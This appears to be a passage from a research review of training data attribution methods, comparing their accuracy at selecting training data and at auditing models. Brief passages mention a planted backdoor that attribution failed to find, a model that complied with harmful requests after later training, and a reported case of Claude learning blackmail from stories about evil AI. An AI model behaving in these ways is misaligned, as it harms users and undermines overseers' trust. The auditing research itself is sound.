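Khaddaj and colleagues first tested whether a change of training data affects small and large language models alike. They trained models on ten datasets, including Wikipedia, books and the output of several selection methods, and recorded the losses on six test sets. The losses of a model with 57 million parameters closely tracked those of a model with 760 million, though the smaller model was trained with 175 times less compute. They explained at least 97 per cent of the variation in the larger model's losses across the ten datasets on four test sets, 89 per cent on a fifth, and 65 per cent on SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension. A model with 40 million parameters, trained with 370 times less compute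 than the 760-million-parameter model, predicted its losses poorly on SQuAD and on the trivia test TriviaQA.

The small models' losses rose and fell with the large model's even on two tests where the small models did no better than guessing.

Khaddaj and colleagues computed TRAK attribution scores on image classifiers of different sizes and used them to predict the largest classifier's outputs. On ImageNet, the linear datamodeling score (LDS) fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 with a proxy 1,000 times smaller than the largest classifier. On CIFAR-10, too, the LDS fell sharply only when the proxy was more than 1,000 times smaller. So attribution loses little accuracy with a smaller proxy, but an LDS of 0.21 is already low. Khaddaj and colleagues blame the low score on both the estimation method and training randomness, and warn that better methods might depend more on proxy size.

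One experiment used DsDm to choose pretraining text for a model with 760 million parameters, with proxies of between 125 million and 760 million. The results were tested on SQuAD and on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. Every proxy selected much better data than random choice, but the benefit began to fall when the proxy's training compute dropped to a quarter of the large model's.

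This is good evidence that selection works with scores from a model other than the one being trained. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that proxies orders of magnitude smaller can be as effective for both attribution and selection, but only their attribution results support such a large factor. Their smallest proxy for selection had a sixth of the large model's parameters and used about a thirty-seventh of its compute. They scaled training data with model size, so compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters, and a quarter of the compute corresponds to a model about half the size. They measured the LDS only for image classifiers, so it is unclear how much less accurate the smaller language models' scores were.

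### Coarser and cheaper gradients

In *QLESS*, Ananta, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2025) made the scores themselves cruder. *LESS* stores each gradient as 8,192 16-bit numbers. *QLESS* reduces each number to as little as one bit, which records only whether it is positive or negative and cuts storage from 16.5 to 1.0 gigabytes. The researchers then selected 5 per cent of the data and averaged the results on three benchmarks.

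| Model | Random 5% | One-bit gradients | 16-bit gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 70.35 | 70.72 | 71.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.71 | 65.93 | 66.22 |

One-bit gradients kept about 40 per cent of the benefit over randomly chosen data on Qwen and 80 per cent on Llama. Neither percentage is reliable, because the whole benefit is about as large as the spread between runs. On Qwen, two-bit gradients did better than eight-bit ones, presumably by luck.

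Rounding gradients to their signs leaves the ranking almost intact. After the random compression that *LESS* applies, the share of signs on which two gradients agree depends on the angle between them. A cosine similarity of 0.1 gives agreement on about 53.2 per cent of signs, and 0.2 gives 56.4 per cent. With 8,192 signs, chance moves these figures by only about half a percentage point. *QLESS* therefore shows that the gradients need little precision, but it doesn't show that selection still works when the scores are badly wrong.

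Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *LESSER*, changed the scores far more. Computing a full gradient requires a backward pass through the whole model. They used only the gradient of the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a probability for each possible next token. For one token of an answer, this gradient is

(p − e) hᵀ,

where h is the internal state, p is the list of predicted probabilities, and e is a list with 1 for the correct token and 0 for all the others. The model calculates h and p anyway when it reads the text, so no backward pass is necessary. Scoring a pool of 197,196 examples took about 3 hours on one GPU, compared with 56 for *LESS*.

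The two methods chose very different data. With 5,000 examples to select for Llama-2-7B, they had only about 360 in common on average, compared with 127 expected by chance. The median Spearman correlation between their rankings was 0.52 across 20 combinations of model and task. Yet the benchmark results were close. These are averages over the same 20 combinations:

| Examples selected | *LESS* | *LESSER* | Random |
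|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 50.6 |
| 5,000 | 54.1 | 53.9 | 51.0 |
| 10,000 | 54.7 | 54.4 | 53.6 |

To explain this, Zhang and colleagues compared the combined gradients of whole training batches, after subtracting the gradient of an average random batch. The cosine similarity was 0.29 between *LESSER* and *LESS* batches, 0.53 between two *LESS* batches, and about zero between random and *LESS* batches. Many different arithmetic problems change a model's weights in similar directions, so two methods can choose different problems and still train the model in a similar way.

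This is the best evidence that selection does not need the right score for each example, but it has two weaknesses. The correlation of 0.52 is between the two methods' rankings, and neither ranking was checked against the true effects of the examples, so *LESSER* may be at least as accurate as *LESS*. The methods also differ in more than the choice of layer, since *LESS* uses four checkpoints from a preliminary training run and *LESSER* uses only the original model.

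Zhang and colleagues also tested a method whose results undermine their explanation. This method compares the model's internal states instead of gradients, and its batches had a similarity of only 0.03 to those of *LESS*. It still averaged 54.3 with both 5,000 and 10,000 examples, about the same as the two gradient methods. A method can evidently do as well as *LESS* without training the model in the same direction.

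### Comparison with random data

If quite different selections give the same average, selection may matter little on these tests. The margin over random data is partly due to chance. In the 5,000-example row, random data did badly mainly because of one combination of model and test, in which OLMo3-7B scored 28.7 on grade-school mathematics, against at least 73 with every other method. Without that combination, *LESS*'s advantage over random data falls from 3.1 points to 0.9. With 10,000 examples, also leaving out that combination, the advantage is about 0.8.

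Averages also hide large differences between tasks. With 1,000 examples, Llama-3.2-3B scored as follows on TyDiQA, which tests question answering in many languages:

| Selection method | TyDiQA |
|---|---|
| *LESS* | 66.4 |
| *LESSER* | 63.3 |
| Random | 53.7 |
| Internal states | 45.7 |

Selection clearly works here, and the scores that take less compute keep about three quarters of the benefit. But on grade-school mathematics with 5,000 examples, the same model scored 40.0 with data selected using internal states, about 34.5 with either gradient method, and 33.3 with random data.

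Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) also found mixed results in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, whose tests Zhang and colleagues reused. On Llama-2-7B, the gradients from *LESS* selected the best data for three of five tasks. Random data often matched or beat popular selection methods, especially when the developer could train on more examples. When the candidates came from a different pool, selecting by similarity of internal states or text embeddings worked as well as *LESS* or better.

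The rule for turning scores into a selection mattered too. The original *LESS* rule, which ranks each candidate by its best score on any reference example or subtask, did worse than the alternatives on three of the five tasks. For small selections, it worked better to go through the reference examples in turn, choosing the highest-scoring remaining candidate for each, even though the scores were the same. A developer could therefore get a better model by changing the selection rule, without making the scores more accurate.

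Results for pretraining are also mixed. Matlin and colleagues describe both gains and losses from methods such as DsDm and MATES. Jiao and colleagues found that attribution did better or worse than random selection depending on how much randomness they added when choosing data.

Attribution also has to justify the compute it uses. The compute figures in *LESSER* imply that computing *LESS* gradients for the whole pool takes about 1.6 times as much compute as fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on that pool for two passes. But a developer can reuse the gradients for several tasks, and training on everything is not always better. In the *QLESS* experiments, Qwen scored slightly lower after training on the whole pool than on a random 5 per cent. Still, a fair comparison would give the random baseline the same compute. For pretraining, Matlin and colleagues call for tests against selectors that need less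 compute, with total compute held equal.

Selection has a clearer advantage when most of the pool is irrelevant or faulty. Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train a model to solve an arithmetic puzzle that made up only 11.8 per cent of the available problems. Selecting problems with output-layer gradients led to the same final accuracy as selecting them with full gradients, and it reached the final accuracy of random selection in 70 per cent fewer steps. In another test, they replaced the rewards for half the problems with coin flips and selected 128 problems. Random selection would include 64 of the spoiled problems on average, while selection with full gradients included 35 and selection with output-layer gradients included 38.

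Removing a bias from the scores can matter more than any of these changes. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Zachary Coalson and others tried to reduce toxic output from a small language model. Removing the 10 per cent of documents with the most influence on toxicity reduced toxic output by at most 10 per cent. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33 per cent but damaged the model's general ability. Shared function words and odd tokens in harmless text had inflated many document scores. When the researchers subtracted the influence on non-toxic text and penalised only small clusters of high-scoring tokens, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. They changed the intervention as well as the scores, so better scores explain only part of this reduction.

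### Lower loss without better answers

Influence scores estimate changes in loss, but a developer usually wants better answers, and Nayak and colleagues found that data that lowers loss more does not always improve answers more. They sorted candidates into ten groups by similarity to the reference set and trained a model on 500 examples from each. With *LESS*, the groups with higher scores reliably gave lower loss on the reference set, while similarity between text embeddings predicted loss poorly. Yet when they trained on the most similar group, embeddings gave better benchmark results than *LESS* on four of the five tasks, a gap that more accurate estimates of the loss would not have closed.

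Vitel and Chhabra looked for a way to predict how well scores will select data without retraining a model for each method. They deliberately mislabelled some training examples, scored the whole dataset, and calculated the share of mislabelled examples that fell in the lowest-scoring 30 per cent, which they call the noise detection rate. Random scores would give a noise detection rate of 30 per cent. To test the measure, they removed the lowest-scoring 30 per cent of the data, retrained, and compared the detection rate with the retrained model's accuracy.

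Averaging the scores across layers and validation examples gave a Spearman correlation between 0.4 and 0.7, depending on the model and the attribution method. Combining the scores by voting gave correlations from 0.2 to 0.9. The measure is therefore a fair guide to which scores clean a dataset best, at least for some methods. But it only concerns bad labels, so a method could detect all of them and still be useless for ranking the good examples.

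A high detection rate does not guarantee a better model either. On Llama-3.2 1B, no method with averaged scores beat random removal, even when the method removed a large share of the mislabelled examples. Many of the mislabelled examples that remained were ranked among the most helpful.

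## How do the same methods perform at selection and at tracing?

Jiao and colleagues' benchmark, DATE-LM, provides the most direct comparison, because it tests largely the same attribution methods at selecting data and at tracing outputs to their sources. Attribution was hardly better than keyword search or a simple quality classifier at selection, but it was usually much better than keyword search at tracing false facts. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if selection tolerates errors better than auditing does.

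The attribution methods tested include LESS, MATES (for pretraining data only), the cosine similarity between gradients, and approximations of the influence function. The baselines do not estimate an example's effect on the model. One is BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with the query. Another compares the model's internal states on two texts, and the rest are classifiers built for the specific task.

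### Selecting data

For pretraining, Jiao and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on web text and took checkpoints after 10,000 and 30,000 steps. Each method scored a million further passages, with LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) as the reference set. The model then trained for 200 more steps on the 100,000 passages selected. These are its average scores on seven tests, mostly of science and common sense:

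| Selection method | From 10,000 steps | From 30,000 steps | Compute, relative to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random data | 46.73 | 49.83 | 1 |
| Keyword search | 47.49 | 50.26 | 1 |
| Similarity of internal states | 47.54 | 50.23 | 4.3 |
| Gradient similarity | 47.56 | 50.26 | 11 |
| MATES | 47.76 | 50.13 | 1.13 |
| Quality classifier | 47.73 | 50.63 | 1.07 |

A different training seed changes these averages by up to 0.1. Every method beat random data by more than that, but most of the differences between methods are too small to matter. The quality classifier rates how educational a passage is and uses no information about the model or the reference set, yet it tied with MATES at the early checkpoint and beat every other method at the later one.

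More accurate scores would probably not have changed this. At 30,000 steps, Jiao and colleagues also measured effects directly, by training the model for one step on a candidate and checking how its performance on the reference set changed. Data chosen this way gave an average of 50.36, barely above gradient similarity and still below the classifier, probably because passages that help a model guess the last word of a story don't necessarily help it answer science questions.

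Before ranking, Jiao and colleagues added random noise to every method's scores to make the selected data more varied. Whether attribution beat random data depended on the amount of noise, which they call the temperature, and the attribution methods needed more of it at 10,000 steps than at 30,000. Adding a suitable amount of noise therefore improved selection, even though it made the rankings less accurate. The table gives each method's result at the best of four temperatures, which slightly favors every method over random selection, because random selection has no temperature to tune.

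Attribution brought no benefit in fine-tuning. Each method chose 10,000 of 200,000 instruction examples for Llama 3.1 8B, using sample questions from the target test as the reference set.

| Selection method | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Reasoning (BBH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average of three draws | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 |
| Keyword search | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 |
| Internal states, averaged over the text | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 |
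| Gradient similarity | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 |
| *LESS* | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 |

The three random draws differed from one another by 1 to 1.5 points, so *LESS* was level with random data on two tests and somewhat worse on the third. This version of *LESS* used one checkpoint instead of several, which may have weakened it. Only selection by internal states beat all three random draws on more than one test.

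### Finding unsafe examples

For the filtering task, Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 10,000 ordinary conversations plus 66 to 97 unsafe ones. They averaged each training example's scores over a reference set of 10 or 30 other unsafe prompts with their answers, so some errors could cancel, as in selection. They evaluated the rankings by average precision, on which a random order would score below 0.01.

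In a harder version, they added 66 to 121 examples in which an assistant refuses a similar request. Developers include such refusals in real training data to make models safer, so a filter should leave them in. These are the averages over three unsafe datasets for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| *LESS* | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.567 | 0.442 |
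| Similarity of internal states | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| Llama Guard 3 (safety classifier) | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| WildGuard (safety classifier) | 0.827 | 0.817 |

Adding refusals to the data barely affected the classifiers' performance, but the attribution methods scored many refusals as if they were unsafe examples, apparently because the two are similar in topic and style. On JailbreakBench, a set of 70 harmful requests with answers, gradient methods separated the unsafe examples from ordinary conversations almost perfectly in both 1-billion-parameter models. With 100 refusals added, their average precision fell to between 0.37 and 0.60. A method that ranks the refusals and unsafe examples above everything else, but cannot tell them apart, would get about 0.41. This error is especially serious for attribution because learning to refuse a request should make a harmful answer less likely, so a faithful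 score for a refusal would usually have the opposite sign from the score for an unsafe example.

The test also gives the methods clean examples of the unsafe data, which an auditor often lacks. An auditor usually starts with the model's own output. When Jiao and colleagues used the unsafe replies of Pythia-1B, the smallest of their models, as queries, the average precision of *LESS* fell from 1.000 to 0.002 on JailbreakBench and from 0.724 to 0.006 on another dataset, XSTest, which is no better than chance. They attribute the drop to noisy gradients, but the planted examples may not have caused most of these replies. After training on ordinary conversations alone, Pythia gave fully harmful answers to 62 per cent of the XSTest prompts, compared with 74 per cent when the planted unsafe examples were included. If the replies came mainly from pretraining, low scores for the planted examples could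 be correct.

Attribution looks better when it is tested by removing data and retraining. Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 examples that each method ranked as most unsafe, in the version without refusals, and measured how often the retrained model gave fully harmful answers. They compared *LESS* with WildGuard and two other detectors on three models and three datasets. *LESS* gave the lowest rate in all nine combinations, although WildGuard was usually better at identifying unsafe examples. The individual rates are noisy. On JailbreakBench, for example, removing the 30 examples chosen using internal states raised the larger Llama's rate from 60 to 74 per cent. But *LESS* is unlikely to have come first in all nine by luck. The result suggests that it finds examples that matter to the model, even when a classifier is better at recognising unsafe text.

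### Tracing false facts

Earlier tests of fact tracing favoured keyword search, because a sentence that supports a fact tends to share words with the question. Jiao and colleagues broke this link by planting false facts. They took statements about 20 entities and consistently changed half of the answers for each entity, for example from Italy to Canada. A training example might state that caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, was created in Canada. They mixed these with 3,000 unrelated facts and fine-tuned the three models. If a model later answered that Pietro Ferrero died in Canada, the task was to find the altered examples that caused the mistake.

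The first three columns below show the share of relevant examples that each method ranked in its top 50. For the last column, Jiao and colleagues removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each entity, retrained the largest model and counted how often it still gave the false answers.

| Method | Found, Pythia 1B | Found, Llama 3.2 1B | Found, Llama 3.1 8B | False answers left, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
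| Keyword search | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 | 27% |
| Similarity of internal states | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 | 20% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.226 | 33% |
| Gradient similarity | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 | 1% |
| *LESS* | 0.500 | 0.573 | 0.491 | 23% |

*LESS* and gradient similarity beat keyword search on every model. Their lead over internal states shrank as the models improved, and on the largest model *LESS* fell well behind. Even there, the example *LESS* ranked first was almost always relevant, so it would still have worked well for someone reading only the top of the list. The plain dot product, which does not correct for gradient size, did worse than keyword search on the largest model. The influence-function approximations found about as many examples as the dot product on the two smaller models but needed too much memory for the largest.

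The retraining results support the traces, but some of the false answers might have disappeared after any retraining, because the queries were all questions that the original model had answered falsely five times out of five. Removing ten random examples per entity would have shown how many false answers disappear anyway, but the benchmark does not include that control. The comparison between methods is still fair. On the largest model, gradient similarity and internal states found the same share of the planted examples, but removing the examples that gradient similarity ranked highest eliminated nearly all the false answers, while removing those that internal states ranked highest left a fifth of them.

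### Planted evidence and causes

These results are consistent with the idea that selection needs less accurate scores, but they suggest that the idea has been applied too narrowly, because tolerance of error also helps the methods that compete with attribution. If a roughly correct ranking is enough, a quality classifier can produce one with far less computation than gradient similarity needs. Attribution is more useful when the answer depends on what a particular model learned and is hard to infer from the text alone, as with the false facts. Attribution can therefore add the most in a use that requires more accurate scores.

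Finding planted examples is much easier than proving that a particular document caused an output. The researchers planted dozens of examples for each false answer, so they know there are some to find. A top 50 that includes 30 planted examples counts as a good result, but an auditor who blamed one of the other 20 documents would be wrong. Removing ten examples at once also shows little about any one of them, because the other nine may have been enough to teach the false answer.

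The training sentences that state a fact can also differ from the ones that cause a model to learn it. Jiao and colleagues tested their methods on FTRACE, an older benchmark whose training data contain ten sentences supporting each fact. With Llama 3.1 8B, keyword search ranked 87 per cent of the supporting sentences in its top 50, and *LESS* only 4 per cent. Yet the model still answered 39 per cent of the questions correctly when it was retrained without keyword search's top ten, and 29 per cent when it was retrained without those of *LESS*. *LESS* was therefore better at finding what the model had relied on, even though it found few of the sentences that state the fact. An auditor might need either kind of sentence, depending on whether the aim is to check a claim or to explain why the model made it.

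### Does the LDS predict usefulness?

Three papers report the linear datamodeling score (LDS) alongside results in applications, and the rankings of methods by LDS and by application results agree only some of the time. This suggests that researchers can't compare methods on the LDS alone and skip testing them at selection and tracing.

*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) introduces AirRep, a small text encoder trained to predict influence. Sun, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on about 10,000 random subsets of data and recorded the losses. They then trained the encoder so that ranking the subsets by similarity to a query matched their ranking by loss. This training objective is very close to what the LDS measures.

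STRIDE, the method of Dagli and colleagues, works from subsets without retraining on them. It learns a small correction to a fixed model's outputs for each subset, meant to imitate further training on that subset. For a given query, let y be the list of changes in loss that the corrections produce, and let M be a table with a 1 wherever an example belongs to a subset. The attribution scores w are those that minimise

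½‖y − Mw‖² + λ‖w‖₁.

The first term makes the scores of a subset's members add up to the subset's effect, and the second pushes most scores to zero. There are far fewer subsets than examples, so many sets of scores would fit those effects, and the method works only if a few examples account for nearly all the influence. If 50 of the 11.4 million examples matter, the method should in theory need roughly 600 subsets, and Dagli and colleagues used 1,000.

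Both papers test selection on FLAN, a collection of 66 language tasks. For each task, a method picks 1,000 examples from a pool of 100,000, and a new model trains on them. Dagli and colleagues report these results, where F1 measures the overlap in words between the model's answers and the correct ones:

| Method | LDS on FLAN | F1 after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Random data | – | 42.97 |
| TF-IDF (word matching) | 0.025 | 49.47 |
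| LoGra (compressed influence function) | 0.133 | 49.94 |
| *LESS* | 0.164 | 49.51 |
| STRIDE | 0.193 | 49.65 |
| AirRep | 0.211 | 49.66 |

AirRep's LDS is eight times that of word matching, but the two methods help selection almost equally, probably because the LDS test is harder. Random subsets of FLAN all contain nearly the same mixture of 66 tasks, so a method must make fine distinctions to predict which subset will help a query more. Selecting data for one task mainly requires finding examples of that task, and shared words are often enough for that.

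Sun and colleagues found a somewhat clearer order that agrees better with the LDS, with AirRep and the gradient methods ahead of word matching and ordinary text embeddings. However, ordinary embeddings still beat random data, even though their LDS on FLAN was only 0.009.

LDS rankings also only partly matched the results of a simple tracing test, in which Sun and colleagues checked whether the highest-scoring training example shared the query's label. The label was the task in the FLAN collection, the source dataset in Tulu, and safe or unsafe in SafeRLHF. On FLAN and Tulu, methods with a higher LDS generally did better. On SafeRLHF, ordinary text embeddings were right 91 per cent of the time and AirRep 87 per cent, although AirRep's LDS was much higher (0.46 against 0.27).

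The widest disagreement comes from a test for leaked benchmark problems. Dagli and colleagues planted 100 copies each of problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark, in the training data of small language models. The models then solved more than 80 per cent of the leaked problems and only about 10 per cent of the others. For each leaked problem, the researchers checked whether a method gave the training copy an extreme score. LoGra did so for 62 per cent of the problems and STRIDE for 33 per cent, although STRIDE had the higher LDS in all of their language-model tests. AirRep ranked the copy in its top ten 92 per cent of the time, but it did so about equally often whether or not the model had memorised the problem. It was recognising identical text, so its rankings can't show whether the text had affected the model.

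Even LoGra's 62 per cent is less useful than it looks, because Dagli and colleagues counted both the top 100 and the bottom 100 scores as extreme. In one model with 45 leaked problems, the copy was near the top for 15 and had a strongly negative score for 12, as if seeing the problem had made the model worse at solving it. An auditor who read only the top of the list would have missed two thirds of the leaks. (With 100 copies, a score near zero for any one of them could be right. A strongly negative one is harder to defend.)

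Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, studied attribution without access to the trained model. They trained substitute models on the same data, computed TRAK scores from them, and used the LDS to test how well the scores predicted the behaviour of the original kind of model. For the image classifier ResNet-9, substitutes with the same design gave an LDS of 0.32. A simplified version with 1.5 per cent of the parameters gave 0.21, while ResNet-18, a larger network with a different arrangement of layers, gave only 0.10. Training the substitutes to imitate the original's outputs barely helped. An outside auditor who can query a model but does not know its design is therefore in a weak position.

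Zhang and colleagues scored a set of Wikipedia text using GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning on it. The LDS was 0.18 before and 0.16 after. The selection results agreed with the LDS, since the best 60 per cent of the data by either set of scores trained about equally good models, both better than with random data. This is convenient for a developer, who can score the data before fine-tuning on any of it. But the earlier scores would be a very odd explanation of the fine-tuned model, despite their higher LDS, because they came from a model that had not yet been trained on the data.

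## Which audits need faithful scores for single examples?

An audit needs a faithful score for a single example when the investigator blames that example and nobody has checked by retraining. Many audits don't blame a particular example. An investigator may only want a list of examples to look into, may want to know whether one source of data was at fault, or may conclude that nothing in the data was responsible, which even perfect scores for single examples can't establish.

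| Claim | Most damaging error | Evidence that would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| These examples are worth investigating | Missing every real cause | A ranking better than chance, if someone then checks each candidate |
| This source of data caused the behaviour | A bias for or against one source | Retraining without the source, compared with removing as much other data |
| This example caused this output | A false alarm or a wrong sign, and a wrong size if the claim states an amount | Replaying the training run without the example |
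| Nothing in the data caused it | A miss | Retraining without everything that could plausibly have caused it |

### A list to investigate

A ranking can supply good suspects even if it misses most of the guilty examples. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, fine-tuned chat models on 5,000 examples, of which 250 were harmful, and used harmful answers as queries. *LESS* ranked the training data for Llama-2-7B as follows:

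| Place in the ranking | Harmful examples found | Share that were harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 9 | 90% |
| 11–50 | 21 | 54% |
| 51–100 | 12 | 24% |
| 101–250 | 18 | 12% |

Five per cent of randomly picked examples would be harmful. Someone who reads only the top ten examples will see what kind of data to suspect, although the top 250 contain less than a quarter of the harmful ones.

The same method can also fail completely. When Li and colleagues planted a backdoor in Llama-3-8B, so that a trigger in the prompt set off bad behaviour, the planted examples made up about 6 per cent of *LESS*'s top ten, hardly more than chance. An investigator can't tell from the scores alone whether the method has worked, so somebody has to check the candidates by removing them and retraining the model.

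Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a model on 10,000 examples, and the scores have a correlation of only 0.3 with the true effects. If both follow a normal distribution, the 100 highest-scoring examples include five or six of the 100 most influential, while 100 random examples would include one. If the developer kept the initial parameters and data order, retraining once without a candidate measures that candidate's exact effect on this model. Finding the five or six therefore takes 100 runs, compared with about 560 for a random search. Testing the other candidates uses computing time, but the developer won't wrongly report them as influential.

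An auditor who suspects a single decisive example needs far fewer runs. The first run removes all 100 candidates. If the behaviour survives, none of them was necessary for it. If it disappears, the auditor puts half of them back and keeps halving the group that must contain the cause, which takes seven more runs. A ninth run should then remove only the last remaining candidate. If two examples were each enough to teach the behaviour, the halving can end at an example that didn't teach it, and the ninth run would reveal the mistake.

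Checking takes much more computation if nobody can replay the original run, because training randomness then obscures the effects. Suppose six of the 100 candidates each shift the behaviour by as much as the standard deviation between runs, which would be a very large effect for one example, and the other 94 have no effect. With 13 runs on the full data and 13 without each candidate, a test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate will detect about 80 per cent of the real effects. That takes 1,313 runs and flags about five real causes and about five examples with no effect. Repeating the test on those ten with fresh runs takes another 143. About four real causes remain, and in roughly one investigation out of five, so does an example with no effect.

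One training run of the small image classifier that Ilyas and Engstrom used takes three to five minutes, so on one GPU the 100 replays would take five to eight hours and the noisy version would take three to five days. If the effects were a tenth as large, the noisy version would need 100 times as many runs. For a large pretrained model, even the nine runs of the halving search would take too much compute.

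When auditors can retrain the model, a weak score is enough to start an audit that names a single example, because the evidence comes from the retraining. The third premise of the argument, that an audit needs a faithful score for each example it names, therefore applies in full only when nobody can retrain the model.

### Ten examples for a human reader

Some investigators skip the check and show people the highest-scoring examples as an explanation. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, tested how well this works. They fine-tuned three small language models, scored about 86,600 training examples for each of 1,000 test instances, and tried to rebuild each instance's gradient as a weighted average of the gradients of ten chosen examples. Their measure is 0 decibels if the result is as good as guessing zero, and negative if it is worse. The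 ten examples that *LESS* rated most influential got −22 decibels, ten random examples got −2.6, and the ten best matches from a keyword search got +22.

They give two reasons why top-ranked examples can be poor explanations of an output. Outliers and mislabelled examples often score high for nearly every output, so they do little to explain any particular one. The highest-ranked examples also tend to be redundant.

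However, the measure exaggerates the problem because the weights have to be positive and add up to 1, so the average cannot scale down large gradients. Ten examples whose gradients pointed in exactly the right direction but were 13 times too long would score −21.6. Examples with almost no influence scored close to 0, probably because an average of tiny gradients is nearly the same as guessing zero. The result is good evidence that the top-ranked examples have unusually large gradients, but weaker evidence that they are irrelevant. Schoenegger and Roth also warn that relevance in their sense doesn't guarantee that an explanation is faithful.

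Choosing a more varied ten from the top 100 raised the *LESS* score by only two to four decibels. Changing the query may help more. Kowal and colleagues score training data against a direction in the model's internal states that represents a concept, instead of against single test examples. Simple versions of this method match or beat standard influence functions and run more than 20 times faster.

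### A finding about a source

A claim about a source can be right despite large errors in single scores if the errors cancel when the auditor adds the scores up. A bias that the source's examples share doesn't cancel, so it makes the claim unreliable. If short texts get inflated scores and one website's pages are unusually short, the auditor will overestimate the website's influence, and adding more of its pages will only make that conclusion look more certain.

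*Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) presents a tool that saves a compressed gradient for each training example while the model trains and records which file the example came from. Saving the gradients and the curvature statistics needed to use them added 2.6 per cent to the fine-tuning time of a language model with 1 billion parameters. To judge the sources behind a prediction, the tool takes the highest-scoring examples, sums their absolute scores by source and corrects each sum for how common the source is. It then multiplies each result by the size of the query's gradient on that source's columns.

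Nautiyal tested these verdicts on four datasets of tabular records, against a baseline that uses only the gradient size. The table shows how often the top-ranked source was the right one:

| Dataset | Traceprop | Gradient size alone |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 63.0% | 46.6% |
| Home Credit (loan defaults) | 56.7% | 52.4% |
| Lending Club (loans) | 67.0% | 61.9% |
| Bank Marketing | 48.1% | 50.3% |

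Example scores therefore add some information about sources on three of the four datasets. The fourth is a single survey table that Nautiyal divided into sources afterwards, which may be why it differs. Even the best result is wrong a third of the time, so it could guide an investigation but not settle a dispute with a data supplier. Nautiyal also counts Home Credit as passing a preset threshold of more than 5 points above the best simple baseline, although its lead in this comparison is 4.2 points.

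Adding absolute scores also loses much of the benefit of aggregation. Positive and negative errors would cancel in an ordinary sum, but here both increase the source's total, so a source with noisier scores looks more influential. The tool can export a compliance report that lists individual rows of a source file. A reader could easily take this as a finding about those rows, which the test of sources doesn't support. When Nautiyal used scores to find individual mislabelled examples, the scores did no better than the size of each example's gradient.

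Retraining gives stronger evidence about a source. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* traces a fault that nobody planted. The language model OLMo 2 7B had learned to refuse harmful requests, but after a later stage of training it complied with many of them if they included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. This stage used 378,000 pairs of responses generated by 20 language models, with one response in each pair marked as better. Goodfire's researchers averaged the difference in the model's internal states between complying and refusing, then looked for pairs with a similar difference between the better and worse response.

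Retraining without the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs reduced the harmful behaviour by 63 per cent. Swapping the labels on those pairs reduced it by 78 per cent, and dropping the data from the four worst of the 20 models reduced it by 84 per cent. These findings about groups are sound, and they don't require any particular pair's score to be right. Scoring the pairs cost about $30 in computing time once the researchers had built the probe, compared with $320 for a version of *LESS* and $500 for having another language model judge them.

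An auditor may not need attribution scores to find the source of a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to mention goblins and gremlins too often. The "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions, a rate nearly 80 times that of the other responses. OpenAI then compared outputs for the same training task with and without the words. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the goblin outputs higher in 76.2 per cent of the audited datasets. A text search found many more examples in the fine-tuning data.

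The account mentions no influence scores for single examples, and they would probably have added little. The cause was a reward applied across many outputs, so a list of the most influential outputs would have shown only the reward's effects. Similarly, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) reports a claim about a whole genre, which could be true even if no single story made a measurable difference.

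The size of the scores matters more when the scores determine payments. If a developer divides money among publishers in proportion to their influence, mistakenly doubling one publisher's scores changes every publisher's payment, even if the ranking stays the same.

### A claim about a named example

Audits that assign blame or credit, or examine a contested decision, usually concern one example. An author may want payment because a model learned from a particular article, or a person refused a bank loan may say that one wrong record was responsible. In these cases a single false alarm can do real harm, and a score with the wrong sign identifies an example as a cause of the output when it made the output less likely.

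Grosse and colleagues found early evidence in 2023 that such claims would often be false for large language models. In their units, an influence of 1 predicts that one more copy of a sequence would multiply the probability of the whole reply by 2.7. In the 52-billion-parameter model, no sequence reached 1 on any of the eight queries they plotted. Even values above 0.1, an increase of about 11 per cent, were rare. They concluded that the model had learned such replies from many sequences together.

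The passage about Hal, the spaceship's computer, can therefore be the top result for the shutdown reply without being the reason for it. If its score is exactly right, the passage made little difference to the reply. The ranking still gives information about the kind of text the model draws on, which is what Grosse and colleagues wanted to know.

Before interpreting the rankings, they usually left out sequences whose influence came almost entirely from a few words, because these often looked irrelevant, and showed the next sequence instead. They did not know whether the omitted sequences were errors or real influences. Omitting them is reasonable in exploratory research, but an auditor who skips the top result because it makes no sense has little reason to trust the second.

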